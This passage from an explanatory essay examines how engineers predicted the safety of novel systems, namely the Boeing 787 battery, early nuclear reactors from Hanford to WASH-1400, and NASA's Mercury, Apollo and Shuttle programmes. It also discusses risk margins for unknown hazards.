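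Boeing had based its figure on service experience. GS Yuasa, the battery's manufacturer, had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, and none had failed. Each 787 battery has eight cells, so if the industrial cells had each run for about two years, the rule of three would support a rate of one event per 10 million battery hours. The NTSB found the estimation method consistent with industry practice.

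The weak step was assuming that industrial cells were a good guide to cells in an airplane. Investigators found no documented analysis comparing how the two groups were used or the conditions they operated in. Only the airplane's cells, for example, went through repeated changes of altitude. Boeing had reasoned from a predecessor, which Downer thinks is what makes aviation predictions work, but it had chosen a poor one.

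Boeing's belief that a failure would stay within one cell rested largely on a single test. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a preproduction battery to cause a short circuit. The cell vented smoke, and its neighbours warmed up but did not vent. Unlike a battery installed on the airplane, the test battery had no ground wire, and it was not at its maximum operating temperature of 158°F. After the 2013 events, Japanese investigators ran similar tests on three batteries. The failure spread in the two with a ground wire, one of which they tested at only 86°F, but not in the one without. American investigators later found that the failure could also spread without a ground wire if the battery was at 158°F.

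Engineers also had warnings before the 787 entered service. A development battery caught fire while charging in November 2006, and another vented during a test of the electrical system in July 2009. GS Yuasa and Thales, the electrical system contractor, redesigned the battery after each event, mainly to prevent improper charging. They were learning from failures, as Downer recommends, but the redesigns did not stop one failing cell from setting off the others.

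After the 2013 events, Boeing put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to vent smoke and gas outside the airplane. The FAA's special conditions had not required such an enclosure. The Japan Transport Safety Board never conclusively established how the short circuit had started, but the enclosure is designed to contain an overheating battery whatever the cause, so its value does not depend on an accurate estimate of the failure rate.

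### Experience, innovation and analysis

Critics can object that airliners change more than Downer admits. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Do Airliners Have Teething Problems* describes the 787 as relying on "completely new technologies in materials, propulsion and electronics". Downer himself cites Slayton and Spinardi's finding that many aviation engineers consider the move to composites a radical innovation. He replies that the engineers' reaction shows how conservative the industry is.

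This reply is inadequate because, if every successful innovation counts as a small change, no airliner could count as evidence against the theory. Downer needs a way to measure a design's novelty before anyone knows how it has performed.

His appeal to military experience also has a gap. He writes that military aircraft are orders of magnitude less reliable than civil ones. Engineers can therefore learn from decades of military flying how composites crack or how electronic controls misbehave, but that record alone cannot show that either meets the civil standard. Something else, probably engineering analysis and cautious design, must have supported the move from military to civil use.

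Other scholars have more confidence in engineers' methods. Downer discusses Walter Vincenti, who argues that engineers seek useful results and that philosophical doubts about tests rarely stop them, and Edward Constant, who observes that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer agrees that this is true of most technology, but he thinks a claim about a billion hours is different because it requires near certainty, which a test that is good enough for ordinary purposes may not provide.

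Analysis has a larger role in the theory of fault-freeness, which treats the extra work on critical software as a reason to believe that it has no dangerous faults. Downer calls analysis vital but says it falls well short of delivering the reliability that airliners need. The two sides mostly disagree about how much of aviation's safety record is due to analysis and how much to experience with similar designs. This would be hard to find out, because the industry has nearly always used the two together.

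The 787 case partly supports the defenders of analysis. The NTSB said that the companies should have made a structured comparison of industrial and aircraft use and backed it up with tests. It also faulted them for not repeating the nail test on several batteries. This work might have exposed the wrong prediction before the aircraft carried passengers, though the investigators made these criticisms knowing which assumption had failed.

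### Impossible or only weakly supported?

Downer writes that the reliability of airliners and reactors "should be unknowable". His premises support only the narrower conclusion that tests and calculations alone cannot justify claiming a failure rate near one in a billion hours. They do not rule out claims of more modest reliability, which direct testing can demonstrate if the test conditions are realistic enough.

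A system may be safe even if nobody can show that it is. Nuclear reactors are few and vary widely in design, which makes their reliability harder to know than that of airliners. Downer expects them to be less reliable too, because engineers have to find a design's weaknesses both to assess it and to improve it. This is plausible as a tendency, but a particular new design may still be safe, especially if its builders have left wide margins.

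Even with past experience, someone has to judge whether the old system is similar enough to the new one. Downer acknowledges that even modest changes bring some uncertainty, but considers it much more manageable than the uncertainty about an unproven technology. That seems right for a new airliner with a slightly longer fuselage. For the 787's battery, however, a judgement of this kind led to a prediction that was wrong by a factor of more than 100.

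The argument therefore shows that safety predictions for novel systems are weakly supported, not that they are impossible. That support weakens as the claimed failure rate falls and as the system differs more from its nearest predecessor.

This makes process audits harder. Regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification of an old one, but Downer points out that they can never perfectly define a "light modification". He says the practices behind aviation's record "could never be wholly legislated, audited, and enforced by third parties". An auditor can still ask a developer for a written argument that its evidence from older systems applies to the new one. Such a request would have exposed the gap in the evidence for the 787's battery cells.

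## How were the first nuclear reactors judged safe enough to run?

The engineers who built the first large reactors had almost no earlier reactors to reason from. The B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, began operating on 26 September 1944 to make plutonium for atomic bombs. It started only 22 months after the first chain reaction in the experimental Chicago pile and produced a billion times as much energy (Toffer, 1989, *Evolution of the Hanford Graphite Reactor Technology*).

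The reactor stopped within about a day. Operators had gradually pulled out the neutron-absorbing control rods to keep the reaction going, until they could pull them no further. Some hours later the reactor restarted by itself. People at the plant suspected that water was leaking into the graphite, or that the river water was depositing boron on the tubes. John Wheeler, a physicist advising DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran the plant, worked out the cause from the timing. Fission produces radioactive iodine, which decays over several hours into xenon-135, and xenon-135 absorbs so many neutrons that it can stop the chain reaction. Once the reaction stops, the xenon decays and the reactor can start again. In Web of Stories' *More detailed account of the Hanford problems. Fermi's agreement*, recorded in 1996, Wheeler recalled doing this analysis in one day.

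Operators solved the problem by loading uranium into spare channels. Physicists in Chicago had designed the reactor with 1,500 channels, but DuPont had built it with 2,004. The reactor settled at steady power with about 1,950 in use, according to *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (Bankoff, 2004).

### What the designers foresaw

Wheeler had long worried about something like the poisoning that Toffer calls "unexpected". In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Wheeler's Interview (1965)*, he said he did not know how many memoranda he had written warning of a radioactive poison. In Web of Stories' *That Xenon and Iodine Business*, he said that George Graves, a DuPont engineer, had enlarged the reactor because of the risks Wheeler described to him.

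Dale Babcock, who worked with Wheeler at DuPont, confirmed the worry and gave figures for it in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*. Physicists measure how readily a nucleus captures neutrons in units called barns. Wheeler had calculated that the reactor could tolerate any single fission product below about 150,000 barns. The strongest absorber then known had a value of about 50,000 barns, so a limit three times as high must have looked comfortable, but the value for xenon-135 turned out to be about 3.5 million.

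Wheeler and Babcock had also looked for the effect in a smaller reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The operators had not calibrated their instruments well enough to show it, and Babcock chose not to press them for a better measurement because he needed their goodwill.

The participants disagree about why DuPont added the channels. Babcock recalled arguing for them mainly because many small changes, such as extra holes for instruments, were using up the reactor's spare capacity to sustain a reaction. Bankoff credits Hood Worthington, who led DuPont's design work, and says a one-third margin was normal practice in chemical engineering. Alvin Weinberg, one of the Chicago physicists, remembered DuPont's engineers simply wanting to fill in the corners of the design. He said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alvin M. Weinberg's Interview* that his group had not expected poisoning,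 though they knew it was theoretically possible. A Hanford veteran quoted in the museum's *The Control Room* had heard that DuPont's technical director asked for 500 more tubes because the company would be blamed if anything went wrong.

Most of these accounts date from decades later, and each speaker tends to credit a different colleague. They fit together fairly well if Wheeler identified the type of problem, nobody predicted its size, and DuPont included a margin for problems in general. On that reading, the xenon was closer to an underestimated hazard than an unknown one. The spare channels worked because they could compensate for a loss of neutrons from almost any cause.

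The extra channels kept the reactor productive but did not protect the public, because xenon poisoning stops a reactor, which is safe. Babcock thought that without them the plant would at first have made no more than about 100 grams of plutonium a day, instead of the planned 250. Toffer describes the equipment that was there for safety. Nine horizontal rods, 29 vertical rods and a boron solution could each stop the reaction, and heavy flywheels kept the cooling pumps turning during a power failure until steam-driven pumps took over.

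### Trials on paper

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the US agency that then owned all the country's reactors, set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. The first engineer on the committee resigned after one meeting. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) reports that he gave other duties as his reason, but he had told Teller that safeguards should be based on experience and that the reactors were too new to provide any.

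Teller thought it was too dangerous to learn about reactor safety in the usual way, by trial and error. He reasoned that a mistake in making a car might kill up to ten people, but a mistake in a badly placed reactor could endanger a whole city. He concluded that "the trials had to be on paper".

The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and to show that their safety equipment would prevent it. Its members then tried to think of a worse plausible accident, and if they succeeded, they judged the designers' analysis inadequate. By 1951 the AEC was requiring a written hazards summary report for each planned reactor. Designers had to list every hazardous feature they knew of, along with the experiments, calculations and assumptions they had used to assess it. They also had to estimate how much radioactive material would escape if the safeguards failed,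 and to describe the site's drainage, earthquakes, weather and population.

North Carolina State College went through this process to build the first civilian reactor, on a busy campus. *Part II*, a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, describes how the committee asked about fire, sabotage, earthquakes and a "runaway", a sudden surge in the chain reaction. The college chose a type of reactor in which a surge tends to shut itself down. The AEC let construction begin once the college had dealt with the main design questions, but withheld the uranium fuel until the college had resolved the rest. This gave the AEC leverage, because a reactor without fuel is harmless. The reactor started up in September 1953.

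The hazard report was a useful procedure because the reviewers were experts who tried to find accidents the designers had missed, and because they could recommend against a reactor. Otherwise, the committee could have treated it as a form to fill in. The report would still omit any accident that neither side imagined, so the committee relied on distance between reactors and the public to limit the harm from such accidents.

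### Limiting the harm from any accident

In 1955, McCullough, Mills and Teller described in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors* how the committee's successor reasoned. Reactors had caused practically no serious accidents, so there were no statistics from which to calculate risk as an insurance company would, and deciding what risk was acceptable took judgement. They did not find this record very reassuring, and wrote that operators should be as cautious after ten safe years as on the first day.

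Physicists could calculate how much radioactive material a reactor contained, because the amount depends mainly on how much power the reactor has produced and for how long. McCullough and colleagues considered a reactor producing 250 megawatts of heat, enough to generate about 60 megawatts of electricity. A day after shutdown, it would hold about 300 million curies of radioactivity, the equivalent of 300 tons of radium. A year's fission products would weigh only about 100 kilograms, but they could raise contamination to the permitted limit throughout a layer of air one kilometre deep and 1,000 kilometres on each side.

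An upper limit on what can escape makes it possible to plan for an accident without knowing how it will start. Mazuzan and Walker give the rule of thumb that the Safeguard Committee had developed by 1948 for the area around a reactor that its operator had to control:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A 10-megawatt (10,000-kilowatt) reactor needed a radius of one mile, and a 250-megawatt reactor needed five miles. A power station generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity, which takes roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, needed about 17 miles.

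The formula assumes that something has gone badly wrong, that the reactor has no containment building and that half of its fission products have drifted away in a cloud. The committee also allowed for weather and evacuation time. Because the formula includes nothing about valves, pumps or operators, the calculation is the same whether the accident comes from a broken pipe, sabotage or a cause nobody had thought of. The committee assumed that a person at the resulting boundary would receive 300 roentgens, an extremely severe dose, so the distance was not safe in the ordinary sense. The rule limited the number of people in the greatest danger, and the committee recommended keeping large towns and important industry out of a further zone beyond the boundary.

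This protection took up a lot of land. A circle with a 17-mile radius covers about 900 square miles, and electricity companies wanted their plants close to their customers. General Electric (GE) found an alternative at West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Albany and two neighbouring cities, where it put a submarine reactor inside a large steel shell. McCullough and colleagues recommended gas-tight buildings for the same purpose, which they expected to hold back most of the radioactive material after a runaway or a loss of cooling. By 1956 the AEC expected containment to replace or supplement isolation.

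In *Determination of Reactor Exclusion Radii*, a letter to the AEC's chairman, McCullough (1958) admitted that such engineering features were "not strictly equivalent to exclusion distance". One important difference is that a reactor accident may damage the building meant to contain it but cannot shorten the distance to the nearest town.

The change also made the standard easier to relax. In 1958 the committee reviewed a small power reactor near Elk River, Minnesota. The company calculated that, in the worst credible accident, someone at the site boundary for eight hours could receive 4,800 rems to the thyroid. The committee and the AEC's staff thought that accepting this figure might imply a standard dose that was far too high. They still recommended approval, on condition that the containment met its specified leakage rate and that the reactor had more land around it. The committee admitted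 that it had relaxed its earlier practice. One member later pointed out that nobody had analysed how likely the worst credible accident was.

### A reactor destroyed on purpose

Engineers could at least check trials done on paper against real ones if the reactor was small and far from any town. At a government test site in Idaho, engineers from Argonne National Laboratory built the BORAX-I reactor in an open-topped tank ten feet across. Idaho National Laboratory explains in its history of the site that hazards would remain speculation unless scientists measured the effects of accidents.

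The engineers began by deliberately causing about 70 runaways in 1953. *Transient and Steady State Characteristics of a Boiling Reactor* reports that the surge in power boiled the water, and the steam pushed water out of the core. The reaction stopped because it needed that water. This happened even when power was growing by a factor of about 2.7 every five thousandths of a second and peaked at up to 2,600 megawatts.

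On 22 July 1954 they went further and ejected a control rod under conditions meant to destroy the reactor. They had postponed the test by a day because the wind was blowing the wrong way. Power multiplied by e every 2.6 thousandths of a second and peaked at between 13,000 and 20,000 megawatts, at least five times the highest peak of the earlier tests. The reactor released about 135 megawatt-seconds of energy, roughly enough to bring 400 litres of cold water to the boil. The explosion had the force of three or four sticks of dynamite, according to Idaho National Laboratory, and threw debris and black smoke more than a hundred feet into the air.

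The experiments produced better evidence than any committee could get from a report. They showed that a reactor of this type could stop a runaway reaction by itself, and roughly where that protection ended. The seventy successful tests would have misled anyone who expected the 71st, with its faster surge, to end the same way. The results also applied only to reactors that resembled BORAX-I, which sat in a small open tank, so they could not show what would happen inside the containment building of a large power station.

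### Probabilities without experience

Distance and containment limit the harm from an accident, but they do not show how likely one is. In 1950 the Safeguard Committee said its concerns about the Hanford reactors would disappear if someone could show the chance of a disaster was one in a million. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how GE, which by then ran Hanford, tried to estimate accident probabilities but had too little operating experience and computing power to succeed.

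Brookhaven National Laboratory had the same difficulty in 1957 with WASH-740, a study of the worst accident a power reactor might cause. The study estimated that a sudden loss of coolant could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage if the emergency cooling and containment also failed. The AEC relied on a poll of experts for the probability of such an accident. They suggested about one in a million per reactor per year, but the AEC conceded that nobody knew the true figure or ever would.

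An update in 1965 predicted worse consequences, up to perhaps 45,000 deaths, because reactors had become larger. The AEC therefore tried harder to estimate the probability of a major accident and got two estimates. From the limited operating data, Planning Research Corporation could conclude only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once every 500 years. With 1,000 reactors, that would allow two major accidents a year. The other estimate, based on judgement, failure data and diagrams of the reactor's systems, was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year.

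The highest and lowest of these figures differ by a factor of 20 trillion, partly because they measured different things. The one-in-500 figure was an upper limit and mostly reflected how little the reactors had run. By the rule of three, even 1,500 reactor-years without a major accident would only lower such a limit to one in 500. The accuracy of the second estimate depended on whether the diagrams and judgements had left anything out. The AEC's staff considered both estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

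In a dispute over emergency shutdown, GE made an even larger claim. About once a year, each plant had a minor upset, such as a loss of the water supply to the boiler, and the control rods had to stop the reaction. GE calculated the chance that the rods would fail at about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000, which is at least 40 billion times as high. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the AEC, called GE's figure "nonsense".

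Multiplication easily produces very small probabilities like these. If five shutdown devices each fail once in 1,000 attempts, the calculated chance that all five fail together is 10⁻¹⁵. That figure, like similar ones for an airliner's backup parts, is valid only if the failures are independent. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety committee, included shared causes such as electrical fires and manufacturing defects when he estimated one failure in 1,000. A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

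### The China syndrome

Until 1966 the AEC could treat these disputes as secondary, because it expected the containment building to keep radioactive material in after any accident. That year its advisers reviewed plans for two large new reactors, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York. They realised that a melted core might burn through the steel vessel around it and then breach the containment. People called this the "China syndrome", after a joke about how far down the molten fuel would go.

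The basic physics was already well known. Fission products go on giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, and McCullough and colleagues had printed a formula for it in 1955:

P = 0.07 × P₀ × t^(−0.2)

P₀ is the reactor's normal power and t is the number of seconds since shutdown. One second after shutdown the fuel still produces heat at 7% of normal power, and a day later at about 0.7%. After a day, that is about 70 kilowatts for a 10-megawatt reactor and more than 20 megawatts for a 3,000-megawatt one, and nobody can switch it off. The 1955 paper warned that this heat could melt a core, but expected a gas-tight building to limit the damage. Reactors had since grown too large for that to be a safe assumption.

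Containment had seemed to work whatever the cause of an accident, much as distance did. The discovery showed that a single cooling failure could destroy the fuel, the vessel and the building one after another. Weinberg, by then the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote that the industry had previously counted on even the worst accident having no consequences for the public. Afterwards it had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable.

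Some of the AEC's advisers wanted stronger containment and more varied safety systems. GE wanted to make the emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown was not credible, and wanted the AEC to relax the containment requirements in return. Clifford Beck of the AEC replied that GE undervalued independent defences that "differ in nature and in objective". The AEC refused the full trade but partly relaxed its draft containment requirements. The 1965 draft required containment to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling, while the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". The AEC also shifted its research from the behaviour of molten cores to tests of emergency cooling, so it learned less about what would happen if the cooling failed.

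### WASH-1400

Once safety depended on severe accidents being improbable, the AEC needed a better way to estimate their probability. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead the study that became WASH-1400. Hanauer supported the idea but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

Nearly 60 experts worked on the first full probabilistic risk assessment, which calculated the probability of an accident from chains of component failures and their estimated rates. They used fault trees, diagrams that start with an unwanted event and trace it back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers at Bell Labs had created fault trees in 1962 for the US missile programme.

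AEC leaders hoped the study would reassure the public. In May 1973, before he had done much work on the fault trees, Rasmussen gave them the familiar estimate of one in a million for a serious core-melt accident. The draft of August 1974 put the probability of an accident at one in 17,000, nearly 60 times as high. Surprisingly, the draft also found that large pipe breaks and burst reactor vessels, which officials had focused on, contributed less to the risk than small leaks, human error and shared causes of failure. GE had already argued in the 1960s that the AEC was overlooking small mishaps that could lead to a serious accident.

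Critics attacked the final 1975 report, WASH-1400, for incomplete data, flawed calculations and too little peer review. They also objected that its summary compared very uncertain estimates with well-measured risks such as airplane crashes. The NRC partly rejected the study in 1979. About two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, involved weaknesses that the study had identified, and its reputation recovered.

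Wellock's account partly vindicates the study, which traced how parts and people could fail in combination and so found important weaknesses that experts had neglected. But one accident could not confirm the probability of one in 17,000, and later operation could not easily confirm it either if Downer is right that reactors are too few and varied to have a usable track record. The fault trees were more useful for searching for hazards than for measuring the total risk.

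### Rules for unproven designs

The NRC later added section 50.43(e), a provision for unfamiliar designs, to its regulations. It covered power reactors that differed significantly from the water-cooled designs licensed before 1997, or that used new means to perform their safety functions. Developers could qualify in either of two ways.

One route was to show, through analysis, tests, experience or a combination, that each safety feature worked and that none interfered with the others. The developer also needed enough data to check its computer models over normal operation, upsets and "specified accident sequences". A complete set of tests on separate parts could therefore be enough, even if no one had run the whole plant. This route depends on someone having specified the right accidents.

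The other was to test a prototype of the plant. The NRC could then impose extra requirements on the prototype's site, safety features or operation to protect staff and the public during the tests. The reasoning was the same as in the 1940s. If a plant is built partly to reveal how its design fails, the regulator needs some protection that does not depend on knowing those failures in advance.

Kairos Power, an American company, is taking a similar approach with Hermes, a reactor cooled by molten salt at Oak Ridge. The NRC approved its construction in December 2023 as a test reactor, under different rules from those for commercial plants, and the company began pouring safety-related concrete in 2025. The design relies mainly on ceramic coatings around tiny fuel particles, rather than a conventional containment building, to hold in the fission products. Hermes will produce 35 megawatts of heat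 and no electricity, while the commercial reactor it is meant to lead to would produce about 320 megawatts of heat. Under the Safeguard Committee's old formula, which gave no credit for containment of any kind, the test reactor would have needed a radius of about 1.9 miles and the commercial one about 5.7 miles.

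## How accurate were safety estimates for the first crewed spaceflights?

NASA could not keep astronauts away from the rocket, the way regulators could keep the public away from an early reactor, so it relied on uncrewed test flights, investigations of each failure, and equipment that could carry a crew away from a failing rocket. NASA and its contractors also tried several times to calculate the risk, and later flights give a rough check on their estimates.

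### How NASA cleared Mercury and Apollo

NASA used staged exposure in Project Mercury, which put the first Americans into space. The agency raised the danger to people in steps and checked the results before each one. In January 1961 a chimpanzee named Ham rode a Redstone rocket on a suborbital flight. The rocket produced too much thrust, and the capsule overshot its target by more than 100 miles. Engineers corrected the fault and flew another Redstone without a passenger in March. Alan Shepard flew on 5 May.

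Reaching orbit required the larger and less reliable Atlas. The first Atlas to carry a Mercury capsule failed about a minute after launch in July 1960, and engineers strengthened the next one with a steel band. In April 1961 another Atlas failed to turn onto its course, so the safety officer destroyed it by radio. A small rocket on a tower above the capsule pulled the capsule clear, and NASA later flew it again. Two more Atlas flights, one carrying a chimpanzee, reached orbit before John Glenn did in February 1962.

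The escape tower protected the crew against many kinds of rocket failure, because it worked in much the same way whether the guidance, thrust or structure had failed. But it helped only during launch, and a crew returning to Earth with a damaged heat shield had no equivalent protection.

The Saturn V moon rocket made only two uncrewed flights before it carried astronauts. On the second, in April 1968, the rocket shook lengthwise, two second-stage engines shut down early, and the third-stage engine would not restart. Engineers traced part of the trouble to a thin fuel line that had passed its ground tests because frost formed on it and damped its vibration. No frost forms in a vacuum, so the line broke in flight. Engineers redesigned the line and tested the new version on the ground, and the next Saturn V took three astronauts around the Moon that December. Stahl (2026), in *What's keeping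 the Artemis astronauts safe?*, cites the December flight as one of several on which NASA put people aboard a spacecraft it had tested but not proven.

Before a crewed launch, managers hold a flight readiness review, in which the people responsible for each system report its unresolved problems and decide whether to fly. The review can stop a launch over a reported problem, but it could not have caught the weak fuel line before the test flight, because nobody knew that the line depended on frost.

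### Pessimistic estimates for Apollo

Early in Apollo, one forecast predicted that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely, even assuming that every element worked at least as well as anything before it. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021) quotes this forecast and describes a later NASA calculation that put the chance of success below 5 percent. NASA's administrator thought that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the numerical risk analysis. Apollo's head of reliability and safety decided that attention to design reduced risk and that statistics had no value.

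The estimates were far too pessimistic for the spacecraft that eventually flew. Six of the seven missions that set out to land on the Moon did so, and every crew came back. With a 5 percent chance of success per mission, the chance of at least six successes in seven would have been about 1 in 10 million. One reason the estimates were wrong is that analysts filled gaps in their data with deliberately high failure rates, and combining many of these produces an extremely high overall risk. NASA also made the spacecraft safer, especially after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a ground test in 1967.

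Apollo's success does not show that the risk was low, however. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026) reports that NASA's inspector general puts the risk of losing an Apollo crew at 1 in 10 per mission. Nine crews flew to the Moon, and at that risk there was about a 39 percent chance that all nine would return. With 95 percent confidence, nine safe returns rule out only a risk above about 28 percent per mission. NASA had good reason to distrust its early risk estimates, but it had too little flight experience to conclude that it could do without numerical estimates.

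### Recalculating the risk of the Shuttle

The Space Shuttle carried two astronauts on its first launch, in April 1981. Before the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA's managers put the probability of an accident at 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that rate, a Shuttle could have flown every day for about 270 years with one expected loss.

Jones argues that the decision to stop calculating risk led to the Shuttle's dangerous design, which had no launch escape system and put the crew next to the boosters. This explanation of the design is plausible, but a calculation might not have changed the managers' minds. Benjamin and colleagues list two estimates that outside firms made before Challenger. The 1982 estimate was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the 1983 estimate, which drew more on failure data, was about 1 in 35.

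Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, later recalculated the risk using what had been learned over 30 years of flights. Hamlin started with NASA's most recent probabilistic risk assessment, which included lessons from the losses of Challenger and Columbia, and adjusted it to match the Shuttle's design at earlier milestones. The estimated chance of losing the crew on the first flight was 1 in 12, more than 8,000 times the managers' figure.

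The shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 percent. It later rose by about 80 percent, before the Columbia accident, because more debris unexpectedly began to hit the orbiter. This happened after NASA followed a workplace safety directive and stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank. The changes after Columbia cut the risk by about 35 percent.

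Hamlin's study uses a model that the flight record can check only roughly. The Shuttle had one loss in its first 25 flights. If the risk was 1 in 12 on every flight, the chance of exactly one loss was about 26 percent. If it was 1 in 100, the chance was about 20 percent, so the record barely distinguishes the two. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance was only 1 in 4,000. The record is therefore strong evidence against that figure, but the 1 in 12 estimate depends on Hamlin's model. That model could overstate the risk if analysts gave too much weight in hindsight to the two failures that happened, or understate it because they could not include undiscovered hazards.

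The 1983 estimate was within a factor of three of Hamlin's result, so a much better figure than 1 in 100,000 was available. collectSPACE reported that John Shannon, then the Shuttle program manager, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time", which is true of the exact number.

### A margin for what the calculation leaves out

To estimate how much risk a detailed assessment would have missed, Benjamin and colleagues took Hamlin's retrospective model and removed what engineers had learned from the two accidents. They estimated that the full risk just before the 25th flight was about five times what such an assessment could have found at the time.

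They propose adding a margin to cover this difference:

total risk = known risk × (1 + m)

Known risk is the risk that analysts can calculate from the hazards they understand. The margin ratio, m, is the risk from unknown and underappreciated hazards divided by the known risk. If the total risk is five times the known risk, m is 4.

The paper compares several technologies:

| System | Early total risk divided by known risk |
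| --- | --- |
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | about 10 |
| Space Shuttle, before flight 25 | about 5 |
| Atlas rocket | about 3 |
| Delta rocket | about 1 |
| Nuclear power reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Hydro-mechanical devices, from data on aircraft and power systems | about 6 |
| US Army helicopters, missiles and other equipment | about 3 |

Some of these figures are rough. For instance, nobody had calculated the known risk of the hydro-mechanical devices, so Benjamin and colleagues started from data showing that the devices failed up to 12 times as often when new as when mature. They attributed a factor of two to improvements in technology, which left a factor of six.

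WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about 1 per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the predicted rate.

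Three accidents are too few to measure the ratio well. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more would have been about 4 percent, so the study probably underestimated the risk for the world's reactors. But a 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from slightly below 1 to about 12. Also, the study was about American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design.

It is also debatable which hazards the study missed. Benjamin and colleagues count the Three Mile Island accident among them, because the study left out the control room's inadequate instruments. Wellock credits the same study with identifying weaknesses that contributed to the accident. Both can be right, since analysts may foresee an operator's mistake without foreseeing its cause.

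For a complex system with little or no operating experience, the paper gives 4 as a typical value of m. Suppose engineers calculate that a new reactor has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year. With the margin, the estimated total is (1 + 4) × 1/20,000, or 1 in 4,000. If the regulator wants the total to be no more than 1 in 20,000, the engineers must reduce the calculated risk to 1 in 100,000.

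The recommended margin, m, depends on how the developer works. Benjamin and colleagues suggest an m of about 1 for a team that has little time pressure, puts safety before cost and schedule, and uses no significantly new technology. They suggest about 4 for a team developing new technology under significant time pressure, with hierarchical management that gives cost or schedule at least as much priority as safety. Under extreme pressure, m may reach 9. Complicated connections between parts, designs scaled up beyond the organisation's experience, and weak oversight of suppliers also raise the risk.

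An auditor could check for many of these conditions without knowing which hazards the analysts had missed. Evidence about the development process might therefore help set the size of the margin, even though it cannot identify those hazards. But the evidence for the scale is thin, because most of its steps depend on one or two programmes, and those programmes differed in several ways. Soyuz engineers, for example, had less time than Delta engineers but also had no earlier rocket like Thor to improve on, so the data cannot separate the effect of haste from the effect of novelty.

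The margin shrinks with experience. Benjamin and colleagues fitted curves to the record of four launch systems and found that the total risk halved about every 40 flights. They would drop the margin only after at least 125 operations of the same or an equivalent system, and if the risk had levelled off. Their smooth curve fits poorly with Hamlin's account of the Shuttle, in which risk changed in steps. A flight lowers the risk of the next one only if it reveals a hazard that someone then corrects. Hamlin found almost no improvement over the first 25 flights, while the curve implies that risk fell by more than a third.

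### Can the margin apply to a new technology?

Benjamin and colleagues require the known risk to be consistent with results from similar systems that have substantial operating experience and full risk assessments. A first-of-a-kind system will usually fail to meet this condition.

The condition matters because the margin multiplies whatever risk the analysts calculate. Suppose a thorough team finds enough hazards in a machine to calculate a risk of 1 in 100, while a careless team studying the same machine finds few and calculates 1 in 10,000. With an m of 4, their totals become 1 in 20 and 1 in 2,000, so the team that understood the machine less still reports the lower risk.

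Benjamin and colleagues defend a multiplier by arguing that work on known hazards often reduces unknown ones too. After the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for damage from foam, and the same photographs could reveal damage from micrometeoroids. Benjamin and colleagues accept that a repair aimed at one sequence of events would not have this wider benefit.

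Another approach starts with the record of earlier first flights. Cross and Vesely do this in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* because new rockets have failed much more often than calculations predicted. Those calculations usually describe a mature rocket, whose early faults engineers have already found and removed. Benjamin and colleagues counted launches across 15 systems and found that 21 of the first 75 flights failed, or 28 percent, compared with a long-term failure rate of about 7 percent.

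This method does not rely on the analysts' list of hazards, but it needs a group of comparable predecessors. Rocket engineers have dozens, while the builders of the first reactor had none. For a new kind of technology, a margin from past programmes is a reasonable warning that calculations tend to be optimistic, but it does not measure the missing risk. Apollo's early estimates, for example, were too pessimistic.

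### The lunar quarantine

Before Apollo 11, scientists had no figure for the risk that astronauts would bring back a microbe harmful to people, animals or crops. They thought life on the Moon was very unlikely, but they could not rule out such a microbe, and nobody knew what it would look like or what disease it would cause.

NASA used general protections against a possible microbe from the Moon. It isolated the astronauts for 21 days from the time they left the Moon, and built a special laboratory in Houston where technicians handled the rocks in sealed cabinets. Scientists exposed mice, plants and other organisms to lunar material and watched for signs of illness. NASA could take these measures without identifying the microbe, but they still relied on assumptions about it. Three weeks is a long incubation period for many diseases on Earth, but nobody knew whether it was long enough for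 one from the Moon.

The quarantine also leaked. After Apollo 11 landed in the Pacific in July 1969, a diver opened the hatch to pass isolation suits to the crew, which let out cabin air and any dust in it. NASA preferred this to hoisting the capsule onto a ship with the astronauts sealed inside, which it considered dangerous. In a 2023 article in the journal *Isis*, the historian Dagomar Degroot documented leaks and other failures in the laboratory's containment equipment. About two dozen workers came into contact with lunar material after Apollo 11 and had to go into quarantine.

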